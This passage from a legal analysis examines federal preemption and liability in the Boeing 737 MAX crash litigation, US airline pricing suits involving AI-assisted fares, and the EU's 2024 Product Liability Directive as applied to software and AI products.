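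The Third Circuit also drew on GARA in *Sikkelee*, reasoning that Congress would have had little reason to end design claims after 18 years if federal law already barred them. The Justice Department argued that the limit would still matter for claims that a manufacturer had broken federal rules. But the House committee report on GARA supports the court, because the committee expected state law to "govern fully, unfettered by Federal interference" until the 18 years had passed.

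### Boeing's concession and the jury awards

In November 2021 Boeing reached an agreement with families of the people who died in the Ethiopia crash. The company admitted that it had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition that was a legal cause of their losses, and accepted liability for compensatory damages. Families from other countries could claim in Illinois instead of at home, where awards might be much smaller. In return, the families gave up punitive damages against Boeing.

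Giving up punitive damages may have been a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because Illinois did not generally allow them for wrongful death until 2023. The families also gave up a trial over what Boeing had done, so they would not have to prove that MCAS was defective, and Boeing's engineers and managers would not have to explain their decisions to a jury.

Boeing settled most of the claims on undisclosed terms. The first case to reach a verdict concerned Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. In November 2025 a federal jury in Chicago awarded her family $28.45 million. The Standard's *US jury* (2025) reported that this included $10 million for her pain and suffering and $10 million for the family's grief. Interest agreed by both sides brought the total to about $35.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Crash Victim’s Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (2025).

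In May 2026 another jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American. The judge had dismissed punitive damages claims against Boeing executives and suppliers, and Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family of 737 MAX* (2026) reports that the family's lawyers planned to appeal. In August a jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, an engineer with the UN World Food Programme. CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026) calls this one of the last civil suits.

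The Garg family's lawyers said that the verdict "provides public accountability for Boeing's wrongful conduct" (quoted in Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). The verdict did make Boeing pay in public, but the jurors, who deliberated for about two hours, decided only how much the family had lost. The three awards also don't show what the other families received, because families who settle may accept less to avoid the delay and strain of a trial.

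### Whether certification would have protected Boeing

If Boeing had contested liability, it could have argued that federal law required it to build the MAX as the FAA had approved it. Connecting MCAS to a second vane would have been a design change that needed the FAA's approval.

The families might have answered that Boeing employees did much of the approving, but that argument failed in *Sikkelee*. All three judges in 2018 treated a delegate's approval as the FAA's own, because delegates act as the agency's agents and follow its procedures. On that reasoning, a manufacturer can base a preemption defence partly on approvals by its own staff.

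The families would have done better to argue that the FAA would have accepted a safer design. In November 2020 it approved a version of MCAS that compares both angle-of-attack vanes and does not repeatedly push the nose down. This does not prove that the agency would have approved that design in 2017, before anyone had died, but under the *Sikkelee* majority's test, Boeing would have needed clear evidence that the FAA would have refused it.

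Under Judge Roth's test or the Second Circuit's rule, the families might well have lost a claim that state law required a second vane. They could then have argued instead that Boeing had misled the agency. In its 2019 brief, the Justice Department sought to protect approved designs but still listed a failure "to make appropriate disclosures during the type-certification process" among the potentially viable claims. Boeing's admissions in the criminal case would have been strong evidence for such a claim.

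For medical devices, *Buckman* bars a claim that the manufacturer deceived the regulator. The Justice Department argued that a claim over failing to report problems to the FAA does not raise the same concern, because GARA's exception for dishonest manufacturers shows that Congress expected such lawsuits. The Third Circuit nevertheless cited *Buckman* when it rejected Jill Sikkelee's separate claim that Lycoming had failed to report the loose bolts. It let her sue over the approved design but not over the failure to report, which was nearly the reverse of the government's position.

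Neither of the Third Circuit's rulings would have bound the judges in Chicago. The Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind them, had written in *Bennett v. Southwest Airlines* (2007), a case about an aviation accident, that Illinois tort law provided the claim. But the parties agreed on that point, so the court did not need to decide a dispute over certification. *Durnell* would not have settled the matter either, because it interpreted an express preemption clause.

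Kreindler, a law firm that represents crash victims, cites the MAX as an example of an aircraft that met every federal standard and was still unsafe. The crashes show that a type certificate does not guarantee safety. They are weaker evidence that complying with the rules does not guarantee it, because Boeing employees misled the FAA before it granted the certificate. For that reason alone, a court could have refused to let the certificate shield Boeing from liability, without deciding whether it would shield an honest manufacturer.

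### The Lion Air families and the high seas

The families of those killed on the Lion Air flight faced an additional obstacle because the plane crashed into the sea. The Death on the High Seas Act (DOHSA), passed in 1920, lets families sue over deaths caused by wrongful conduct beyond a set distance from the American shore, which is 12 nautical miles for commercial aircraft.

By 2023 only two Lion Air cases remained in the federal court in Chicago. Boeing and two suppliers, Rockwell Collins and Rosemount Aerospace, asked the judge to apply DOHSA to both, and the judge granted their request in an *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023). The Seventh Circuit affirmed in August 2024. It held in *Laura Smith v. Boeing Company* that the families could recover only under DOHSA and that their cases fell under admiralty law, with no right to a jury.

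DOHSA also limits damages. Families can recover their financial losses and, after a commercial air crash, compensation for the loss of the victim's care, comfort and companionship. They cannot recover for their grief or claim punitive damages. In *Dooley v. Korean Air Lines* (1998), the Supreme Court held that they also cannot recover for what the victim suffered before dying. The Stumo award shows how much difference these limits could make:

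| Part of the Stumo award | Amount | Recoverable under DOHSA |
|---|---|---|
| Her experience on the flight | $21 million | No |
| The family's loss of her companionship | $16.5 million | Yes |
| The family's grief | $12 million | No |

Two-thirds of the award, $33 million, was for types of damages that DOHSA excludes. A judge might also have valued the remaining third differently. Most Lion Air families had settled before the Seventh Circuit ruled, but the possibility of such a ruling probably weakened their bargaining position.

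One of the remaining families had lost Andrea Manfredi, an Italian passenger. In a brief supporting the family's petition to the Supreme Court, the law firm Givens Pursley (2025) argued that the Seventh Circuit was wrong to deny a jury, stressing that the family had not designated its lawsuit as an admiralty case. Because that argument concerned who would decide the case, winning it would not by itself have restored damages for grief or for Manfredi's suffering.

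Because the Lion Air plane crashed into the sea, a statute written when most deaths at sea happened on ships determined what the Lion Air families could recover. The difference between the two groups of families had nothing to do with the quality of MCAS or the FAA's review. Both planes had MCAS, and in both it relied on one faulty sensor.

### The end of the criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. On the same day it filed an agreement to defer the prosecution, in which Boeing admitted responsibility for the conduct. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, including $500 million for the families of people killed in the crashes. The department had not consulted the families because it did not consider them victims of the alleged crime. A judge later ruled that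 they were, and that the department had violated their right to confer with prosecutors.

The only individual whom prosecutors charged was Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot for the MAX. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025 the department chose not to prosecute, in exchange for another $1.1 billion. According to Fortune (2025), this sum covers fines, compensation for the families, and Boeing's own safety and quality measures. Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, six days before the Garg verdict.

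Some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit to undo the dismissal, arguing that prosecutors had misled them about the timing of the deal and that it was against the public interest. The court held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the department had consulted the families adequately, during a video call in May 2025, and that the law on victims' rights gave the court no power to review whether dropping the case was right. Ryan, the lead petitioner, is Mick Ryan's widow, and she won her verdict against Boeing that August. In May 2026, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

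The fraud charge against Boeing was about deceiving the FAA, so even a conviction would not have determined whether relying on one sensor was negligent. The FAA dealt with the design by grounding the MAX in March 2019, after several other countries had done so, and keeping it out of service for 20 months until Boeing had changed MCAS and airlines had retrained their pilots. In December 2020 Congress also tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees who certify aircraft on the agency's behalf. The Justice Department can still revive the fraud charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

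## Airline prices and customer decisions under the Airline Deregulation Act

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, now codified at *49 USC 41713*, bars states from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". A passenger who thinks an airline's software overcharged her therefore has fewer options under state law than the family of someone killed in a crash, who can usually bring some kind of claim. The Supreme Court has made an exception for promises the airline itself made. Much may depend on that exception in the suits passengers filed against JetBlue and Delta in 2026 over fares allegedly based on personal data. Neither dispute appears to have produced a ruling on whether the Act preempts the passengers' claims.

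### Why Congress stopped states from regulating fares

Before 1978 the federal Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airlines' routes and fares. States regulated airlines too, under the Federal Aviation Act's saving clause. Congress then decided that competition would give passengers lower prices and better service than regulators could. It added the preemption clause so that states could not bring back the kind of control it had just abolished.

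Preemption has a different justification here than in *Riegel*, where the FDA had examined the catheter before anyone used it. No agency approves domestic air fares. The Act's preemption clause protects fares from state law because Congress wanted the market to set them.

The Supreme Court first interpreted the clause in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). State attorneys general had written guidelines on how airlines should advertise fares, and Texas threatened to enforce them under its consumer protection law. The Court held that the Act barred Texas from doing so. It read "related to" as broadly as it had in ERISA cases, and it dismissed the old saving clause as a relic of the period before deregulation. It also said that some state laws, such as those against gambling, affect fares too remotely to be preempted.

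### The exception for an airline's own promises

In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent-flyer programme complained that the airline had devalued miles they had already earned by introducing blackout dates and limiting the number of seats available for miles. The Court held that the Act barred their claims under an Illinois consumer fraud statute but not their claims for breach of contract. An airline's terms are "privately ordered obligations", so a court that enforces them is not imposing state policy on the airline. But the court may enforce only what the parties agreed, without using outside state law to enlarge it.

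Justice O'Connor would have barred both kinds of claim, because contracts also depend on state law. Her argument is logically strong, but her approach would have left passengers with promises that no court could enforce, and a market does not work well without enforceable promises. The majority also pointed out that the Transportation Department had no system for resolving individual contract disputes.

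The U.S. Supreme Court set the limit of this exception in *Northwest, Inc. v. Ginsberg* (2014). Rabbi S. Binyomin Ginsberg joined Northwest's frequent-flyer programme in 1999 and reached its highest level in 2005. In 2008 the airline ended his membership for "abuse". It wrote that he had contacted Northwest about travel problems 24 times in about seven months, including nine times about bags that arrived late at the carousel. The airline had given him $1,925 in vouchers, 78,500 bonus miles and $491 in cash. Ginsberg alleged that Northwest's real motive was to cut costs before its merger with Delta.

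The programme's terms let Northwest decide "in its sole judgment" what counted as abuse. The trial judge dismissed the contract claim for that reason, and Ginsberg did not appeal that part of the ruling. He instead relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, and argued that Northwest had used its discretion in a way that defeated his reasonable expectations.

All nine justices ruled against him. They held that the clause covers common-law duties as well as statutes, and that his claim concerned prices and services because he wanted his membership back for the cheaper tickets and upgrades. They also held that the Act preempted his claim because the state, not the parties, had imposed the duty of good faith. Minnesota law, which governed the contract, does not let parties opt out of the duty. It also exempts employment contracts for policy reasons, which the Court took as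 a sign that applying the duty to other contracts was a policy choice too.

A passenger may still be able to rely on the implied duty of good faith in a state that lets airlines exclude it from their contracts, but an airline can then remove the duty by adding a sentence to its terms. The good-faith claim that survived Medicare preemption in *Lokken* would have failed under *Ginsberg*, at least if Minnesota law governed it.

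### Software that closes accounts or decides who is bumped

People made the decisions in these cases, but the clause applies however an airline reaches a decision. Suppose an airline's fraud-detection program flags Ruth Keller for abuse because she has filed many complaints, and the airline closes her account and cancels her miles. *Ginsberg* would bar a claim that state law required the airline to treat her fairly, but she could still argue that the airline broke its own terms.

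If those terms refer to the airline's "sole judgment", she might argue that nobody at the airline exercised any judgment. The patients made a similar argument about Cigna's medical directors, and a court might accept hers if staff never looked at the software's output. But an airline can exercise judgment by choosing the software and its rules, so her argument is weaker than that of a patient who was promised that a doctor would decide. She may do better to argue, as the federal government did in *Ginsberg*, that a right to decide who has abused the frequent-flyer programme does not necessarily include a right to expel members for another reason, such as saving money. The Supreme Court noted that Ginsberg could have raised this argument on appeal if he had kept his contract claim.

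Federal rules do cover bumping, when an airline denies boarding to a passenger because it has sold too many tickets. The airline must first ask for volunteers. If too few come forward, it may consider the fare paid or the time of check-in when choosing whom to bump, but its priority rules may not give anyone an unreasonable preference. In January 2025 the Transportation Department raised the maximum compensation to $2,150. A passenger can refuse the compensation and sue instead.

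It is less clear what Keller could sue for. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued an airline for fraud after it bumped him from a flight in 1972 without having disclosed that it overbooked, and the Supreme Court let his case go forward. The Court relied on the saving clause that it later called a relic in *Morales*, so a similar state-law claim would now face a serious preemption defence. Appeals courts also disagree about what "service" means. The Fifth Circuit includes boarding procedures, while the Ninth Circuit has read the word more narrowly to cover matters such as schedules and the choice of markets. In *Ginsberg*, the Supreme Court treated "access to flights" as a service, which favours the airline. If a program chose Keller because of something the airline had promised to ignore, a contract claim would be her safest option.

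### Delta's AI-assisted fares

Airlines have used software to adjust fares for decades. The dispute over Delta began in July 2025, when its president, Glen Hauenstein, said the airline would expand its use of a pricing system from Fetcherr. Delta was using the system for about 3% of flights and planned to use it for 20% of domestic ticket pricing by the end of the year. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025), 24 members of the House quoted Hauenstein's earlier remark that AI would tailor fares to "that flight, on that time, to you, the individual".

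Delta (2025) denied setting prices for individual customers. It told three senators that the system used aggregated data to forecast demand and recommend fares, and that analysts oversaw the recommendations. It also said that it shared no personal information with Fetcherr, that it files its fares publicly, and that customers can compare prices without signing in.

If this account is accurate, Delta is doing roughly what Congress hoped deregulated airlines would do, with faster software. Personal pricing would be harder to reconcile with the Act's reasoning, because competition protects passengers who can compare offers, and a passenger who cannot tell that her fare is based on her own circumstances has less reason to look elsewhere. She can still check a rival airline, however, and an airline that overestimates what she will pay loses the sale.

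The public evidence does not show that Delta used personal data to set fares. A letter from the Office of Sen. Warner (2025) quotes Fetcherr describing algorithms that would consider "customer lifetime value" and "past purchase behaviors", but a supplier's description of its product does not establish how Delta used it. The House members had asked whether Delta accepted the recommendations by default and whether any of the process was automated. The answers would show how much oversight the analysts exercised.

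For a passenger who thinks that an airline charged her a personalised fare, the precedents support some conclusions more firmly than others:

| Claim against the airline | Likely effect of the Act | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State consumer fraud statute | Barred | Inference from rulings on advertising and frequent-flyer terms |
| State ban on personalised fares | Barred | Inference from *Morales* |
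| Breach of the airline's own promise about fares | Allowed | *Wolens* allowed contract claims over frequent-flyer terms |
| Implied duty of good faith that state law makes compulsory | Barred | *Ginsberg* held this for a frequent-flyer contract |
| Federal privacy or antitrust law | Not affected | The clause restricts only states |

### The 2026 lawsuits

In April 2026 a JetBlue customer complained on X that a fare had risen $230 in a day while he was trying to book travel to a funeral. A JetBlue account advised him to clear his cookies or use a private browsing window. The airline deleted the reply, called it an error, and said personal information does not determine its fares. Four days after the exchange, Andrew Phillips filed a proposed class action in federal court in Brooklyn.

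The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *New Class Action Targets "Surveillance Pricing"* (2026), describes three claims against JetBlue, one under the federal wiretapping statute and two under New York laws on deceptive practices and unlawful selling. The plaintiff, Phillips, concedes that personalised pricing is legal but objects to JetBlue's alleged secret collection of the data used for it.

The New York claims look vulnerable to preemption. In 2005 another judge in the same court considered a suit against JetBlue for giving passenger records to a company working on a military security study, contrary to the airline's privacy policy. The judge held that the Act preempted the claim under New York's deceptive practices law but not the contract claim, which failed because the passengers had not lost any money. The decision does not bind the judge in Phillips's case, but a claim about how JetBlue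 sets fares relates more directly to "price" than the 2005 claim did.

The wiretapping claim avoids this obstacle because it rests on federal law. But the federal wiretapping statute generally lets one party to a communication consent to its interception, and JetBlue was a party to its customers' communications with its website. Phillips would have to show that an exception applies, such as the one for interception with a criminal or tortious purpose.

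Another JetBlue customer, Saman Kohanof, instead bases all three of his claims on JetBlue's alleged promises, which fits *Wolens* closely. His *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in California in August, alleges that he paid for a fare advertised with "Free seat selection" and that JetBlue's system then offered him no standard seat without an extra charge. In the complaint's example, that fare costs about $411, compared with $359 for one without free selection. A judge in Brooklyn has also let two customers pursue a contract claim for refunds of security fees, according to Law360's *JetBlue Flyers' TSA Securities Fees Suit Not Preempted*.

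*Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing* (Novak, 2026) reported on 7 December that eight plaintiffs had sued Delta, Sabre and Fetcherr in federal court in Georgia. They allege that Delta sends customers' data to the two technology companies, whose AI systems help decide what each customer pays. Delta repeated its denial. The plaintiffs say Delta's privacy policy promises "the lowest applicable published fare" and allows data sharing only for purposes such as making reservations.

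A contract claim based on that policy would have the best chance of surviving preemption, but the plaintiffs would have to show that the policy is part of the contract. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota held that Northwest's privacy statement was not. Delta could also argue, based on the policy's wording, that each customer did receive the lowest published fare for which she qualified. Unlike the JetBlue passengers in 2005, plaintiffs who overcame both problems could claim a financial loss. For example, a customer who paid $480 when the policy entitled her to a $250 fare would have lost $230.

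Fetcherr may be better protected than Delta. A state-law claim about its role in setting fares still relates to an airline's prices, and most passengers have no contract with Fetcherr that they could enforce under *Wolens*.

Other ticket buyers have sued under federal antitrust law. Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* describes a proposed class action in Seattle alleging that Delta, JetBlue and other airlines kept fares high by sharing pricing information through the Airline Tariff Publishing Company. Delta had cited its filings with that company as evidence that its fares are open to everyone.

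### State laws on personalised pricing

Since 2025, New York has required many sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. Maryland went further in 2026, becoming the first state to ban surveillance pricing specifically, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. Another firm, Faegre Drinker, counts more than 20 other state legislatures with bills to regulate or ban the practice. Some of these bills would let consumers sue for fixed sums.

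If a state applied a ban like this to air fares, airlines would have a strong preemption defence, since the law would directly control how they set prices. A disclosure rule could face the same defence, because *Morales* concerned rules about what airlines had to disclose in their advertising. A state could try to defend a general privacy law by arguing that its effect on fares is too remote for preemption. That argument would be more convincing for a law on how all companies store data than for one on how they use it in pricing.

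### What the Transportation Department can do

Under 49 U.S.C. 41712, the Transportation Department can investigate and stop unfair or deceptive practices by airlines and ticket agents. A 2020 rule defines a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that harm. Secret personalized pricing could meet that definition, because passengers cannot easily avoid a practice they don't know about. The department would still have to weigh the losses of passengers who paid more against any discounts the same system gave others.

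Courts have held that passengers cannot sue to enforce section 41712, and under *Morales* and *Wolens*, states cannot provide a substitute through their own consumer statutes. A passenger can complain to the department, but it decides whether to act, and fines go to the government unless a settlement provides for compensation.

The department has used this power in cases involving software and scheduling. In December 2023 it announced a $140 million penalty against Southwest, whose crew-scheduling system had failed to cope with a winter storm the year before. The airline cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded about two million people. Most of the penalty was credit for compensating passengers, including future ones, and $35 million was a cash fine. In December 2025 the department waived the last $11 million of that fine, citing Southwest's spending on its operations. In January 2025 JetBlue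 agreed to a $2 million penalty for running chronically delayed flights, with half of the money going to affected customers.

The Department of Transportation has done less in public about AI-assisted fares. Hospitality Net's *AI in Air Pricing* recounts that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised in 2025 to investigate any individual pricing. The department told seven organisations in June 2026 that the issue was of "critical importance" but did not confirm any investigation, according to the National Consumers League's *NCL Urges DOT Investigate Airline Pricing*.

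The Federal Trade Commission has been more active. In October, the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Delta, United and JetBlue, to explain how they set prices. The orders are part of a market study and are not accusations of lawbreaking. In August, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), the commission proposed a policy under which failing to disclose personalised pricing may be unfair or deceptive. But the FTC Act exempts air carriers from the commission's power over such practices. The commission could study Delta's fares and perhaps act against a software supplier, but any case against the airline itself would normally fall to the Transportation Department.

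Congress could ban personalised fares without a preemption problem, because the Act restricts only states. *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that the head of the airlines' trade group said at a House hearing in June 2026 that the group would support a ban, but maintained that no airline engages in the practice. Unless Congress also gave passengers a right to sue, they would still depend on the department to enforce the ban.

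## The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive

When a US statute preempts a claim, the injured person has to rely on the regulator. In the European Union, manufacturers must follow safety rules, but people hurt by a defective product can sue even if the manufacturer followed them. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends this arrangement to software, including AI. It covers only certain kinds of harm, so it is much more useful to a patient whose tumour a program missed than to someone whose benefits a program wrongly stopped.

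### When and where it applies

An EU directive requires the 27 member states to pass national laws that achieve a set result. The 2024 directive replaces one from 1985, which left lawyers arguing over whether software was a product. Member states must pass these laws by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this cutoff from 9 December to 8 December. The 1985 rules still govern older products. A major update might bring an older program under the new rules, but the directive's articles do not expressly settle this.

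A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive, and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). At least four states therefore adopted laws before the deadline, and the Netherlands and Slovakia, which were well advanced in the summer, may have done so too.

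A person cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a state misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If the law cannot be read that way, the injured person may have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

For the claims the directive covers, member states may not make their laws stricter or more lenient than its rules, except where it allows. It leaves contract claims and claims based on fault to national law. Neither a contract nor a national law may limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person under the directive, so a member state could not, for example, give AI companies a safe harbour from claims under it.

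### How safety rules affect a claim

The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including safety rules, recalls, the needs of the intended users and any ability of the product to keep learning after sale. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

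Safety rules can help either side, depending on how they relate to the defect:

| Situation | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| The product broke a mandatory rule against the risk that caused the harm | The court presumes a defect, and the manufacturer can rebut this |
| The product met every rule | The court considers this but can still find a defect |
| Obeying the law caused the defect | The manufacturer is not liable |
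| Nobody could have discovered the defect | The manufacturer is not liable, unless national law removes this defence |

Like the American doctrine of negligence per se, the presumption for a broken rule applies only if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A deadline for filing a form, for example, was probably not meant to prevent missed tumours. If the rule did address that risk, the presumption will be hard to rebut, because a product that fails to provide the safety required by law is already defective by definition.

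The defence for obeying the law is narrow. If a regulation required every mammogram program to ignore marks smaller than five millimetres, the manufacturer of a program that missed a four-millimetre tumour would escape liability, because it could not lawfully have sold a program that flagged the tumour. If the regulation instead required programs to find at least 80% of tumours, the manufacturer of a program that found 81% could not use the defence, because the regulation allowed it to sell a more accurate one.

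If a manufacturer argued that it could not change a certified design without another review, much as Lycoming argued about its carburetor, a court would probably hold that the defect was caused by the manufacturer's choice of design before certification, not by the law. Because approval alone does not block a claim, the European rule is closer to the common-law compliance defence than to *Riegel*.

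A manufacturer has a separate defence if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Its own ignorance is not enough. In a 1997 case about the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that this knowledge includes the most advanced research, provided it was accessible. An adviser to the court doubted that a company could be expected to know of research published only in Chinese in a local journal. If the product is still under the manufacturer's control, discoveries made after the sale can also count.

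This defence should not protect an AI company merely because nobody can explain why a neural network gave a particular answer. If ordinary testing would have revealed that the network was often wrong, the defect was discoverable. The defence is more plausible for a failure that no known test could have exposed. Member states may restrict the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Hungary limits it for medicines and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

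Manufacturers can reasonably object that a company may do everything its regulator asks and still have to pay. But a regulator usually judges a product on limited tests before sale, and the company is better placed than a patient to bear the cost of what those tests missed. Companies may also pay less than in the United States, because the directive provides compensation, not punitive damages, and leaves payment for pain and suffering to national law. By December 2030, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, must report on the directive's costs, benefits and effect on insurance.

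### Evidence and presumptions

A patient can rarely prove a defect in software without the manufacturer's records. Under Article 9, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the patient presents facts and evidence that make her claim plausible, whereas an American complaint needs only allegations. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets while still letting the patient use them in the case, and can require the manufacturer to present technical material in an understandable form. According to Reed Smith, the Belgian government has acknowledged that these duties go beyond its existing law.

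If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use, such as an insulin pump that stops because its app keeps crashing. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any harm of a kind typical of that defect.

Under Article 10(4), the court must presume a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption, like all the others.

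How much Article 10(4) helps claimants depends on the country. A rule that accepts likelihood would change little in the United States, where a plaintiff normally has to show only that a disputed fact is more likely than not. A German judge must ordinarily be convinced of the fact, which is a much higher standard. Countries may also differ on what counts as excessive difficulty. Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording, according to Reed Smith, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows it.

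### A missed tumour in Munich

Suppose Ruth Keller had her mammogram in Munich in 2027, and the hospital used a program that had reached the market that January. As in the American example, the program and the radiologist both missed her tumour, and the manufacturer had trained the program on few images of dense breast tissue like hers.

In Europe, a private organisation called a notified body would normally have checked such a program before sale. Its certificate would not block Keller's claim. She could support the claim with her scans, a radiologist's opinion and any published research on how the program performs, and then ask for the manufacturer's test results and complaint records.

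Suppose these show that the program finds 90% of tumours in ordinary tissue but only 60% in dense tissue, and that the instructions list 90% for everyone. Keller could argue directly that the program was less safe than she was entitled to expect. EU medical device rules also require manufacturers to support their performance claims with clinical data. If this manufacturer never tested the program on dense tissue, she could use that breach to have the court presume a defect.

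The presumptions matter most for causation. Out of 100 tumours in dense tissue, the faulty program misses 40, while one that met the promised standard would miss 10. If the better program would find everything the faulty one finds, it would also catch 30 of those 40 missed tumours, so there is a 75% chance that it would have caught Keller's. That might not convince a German judge under the ordinary standard, but a tumour that grows undetected is typical of the harm this defect causes, so the court should presume that the defect caused Keller's harm. The manufacturer could still try to prove that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed her treatment or prognosis.

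The manufacturer cannot reduce Keller's compensation by blaming the radiologist, because under Article 13 a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. National law may, however, let the manufacturer recover some of the money from the hospital. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, Keller can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

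The manufacturer's other defences also look weak. No law required it to neglect dense tissue, and ordinary tests would have revealed the problem. Nor could it escape liability by showing that an update caused the fault after the sale, because the directive holds it responsible for software and updates within its control, including failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The manufacturer might do better to argue that a wrong reading is information, not a defective product. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Keller could answer that the new directive expressly covers software and that she is complaining about how a program works, not about the content of an article. That answer should usually succeed for an image-reading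 program, but the line between information and product may be less clear for a chatbot that gives medical advice. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that the courts will have to clarify when software errors justify compensation.

### A benefit wrongly stopped

Suppose a public office uses another company's program to check disability claims. The program confuses Keller with someone else, marks her as a suspected fraudster, and stops her €900 monthly benefit. By the time she wins her appeal four months later, she has borrowed money at high interest and lost her flat.

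She has no claim under the directive for these losses, even if the manufacturer admits that the program was defective. Article 6 compensates only for three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property that is not used exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes

The manufacturer must also pay for financial losses that result from one of these types of damage, such as wages lost because of an injury. But Keller lost money without first suffering any of them. The error in the benefits office's records does not count as damaged data, because the office uses those records professionally. The false suspicion of fraud is not a listed type of damage either. The legal scholar Cristina Frattone points out in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the directive excludes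 both purely financial loss and violations of personality rights, which protect interests such as reputation and privacy. The disclosure rules and presumptions cannot fill this gap, because they help claimants prove a defect and its effects but do not add new types of damage.

If a doctor diagnosed Keller with depression, she could claim for the illness and its costs. She would still have to show that a program for checking benefits was unsafe and that this caused her illness, and the manufacturer would dispute both.

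Under the directive, the American patient whose nursing care ended because of a forecast could seek compensation for her second broken hip, which is a personal injury, if she proved that the program was defective and caused the fall. She could not recover the nursing bill that her insurer left unpaid, because that is a purely financial loss. ERISA, by contrast, can make an employer plan pay the benefit but not compensate her for the hip. The directive would also treat an insurer as the program's manufacturer if it developed the program for its own use, but not if it only used another company's program.

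Keller has other options in the benefits case. Her appeal can restore the payments, national law may make the office liable, and EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The data protection rules might therefore apply to a company that supplies a program to a benefits office, even if an official approves the result.

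### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, might have made a claim like this easier. It covered claims based on fault under national law, against companies that used AI as well as those that made it. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, it would have created a rebuttable presumption of causation and let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems. It would also have covered damage outside the product directive's list. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of job applicants whom AI discriminated against.

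Industry groups argued that the product directive already covered AI and that the EU should test it before adding more rules. In January 2025, 12 associations called for the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive, warning that it would add legal complexity and discourage investment (MedTech Europe, *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive*, 2025). Two weeks later, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". National governments had shown little interest from the start, according to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Supporters in the European Parliament blamed the withdrawal on pressure from the technology industry, and Axel Voss, the member responsible for the proposal, warned of a "Wild West" approach to AI liability.

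In April, the European consumer organisation BEUC and several civil society groups objected in the *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025) and asked the Commission to start work on new rules to fill the gaps. ECNL, which also signed the letter, described seeking compensation for harm by AI as a "daunting task" in *The EU needs AI liability rules* (2025). The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

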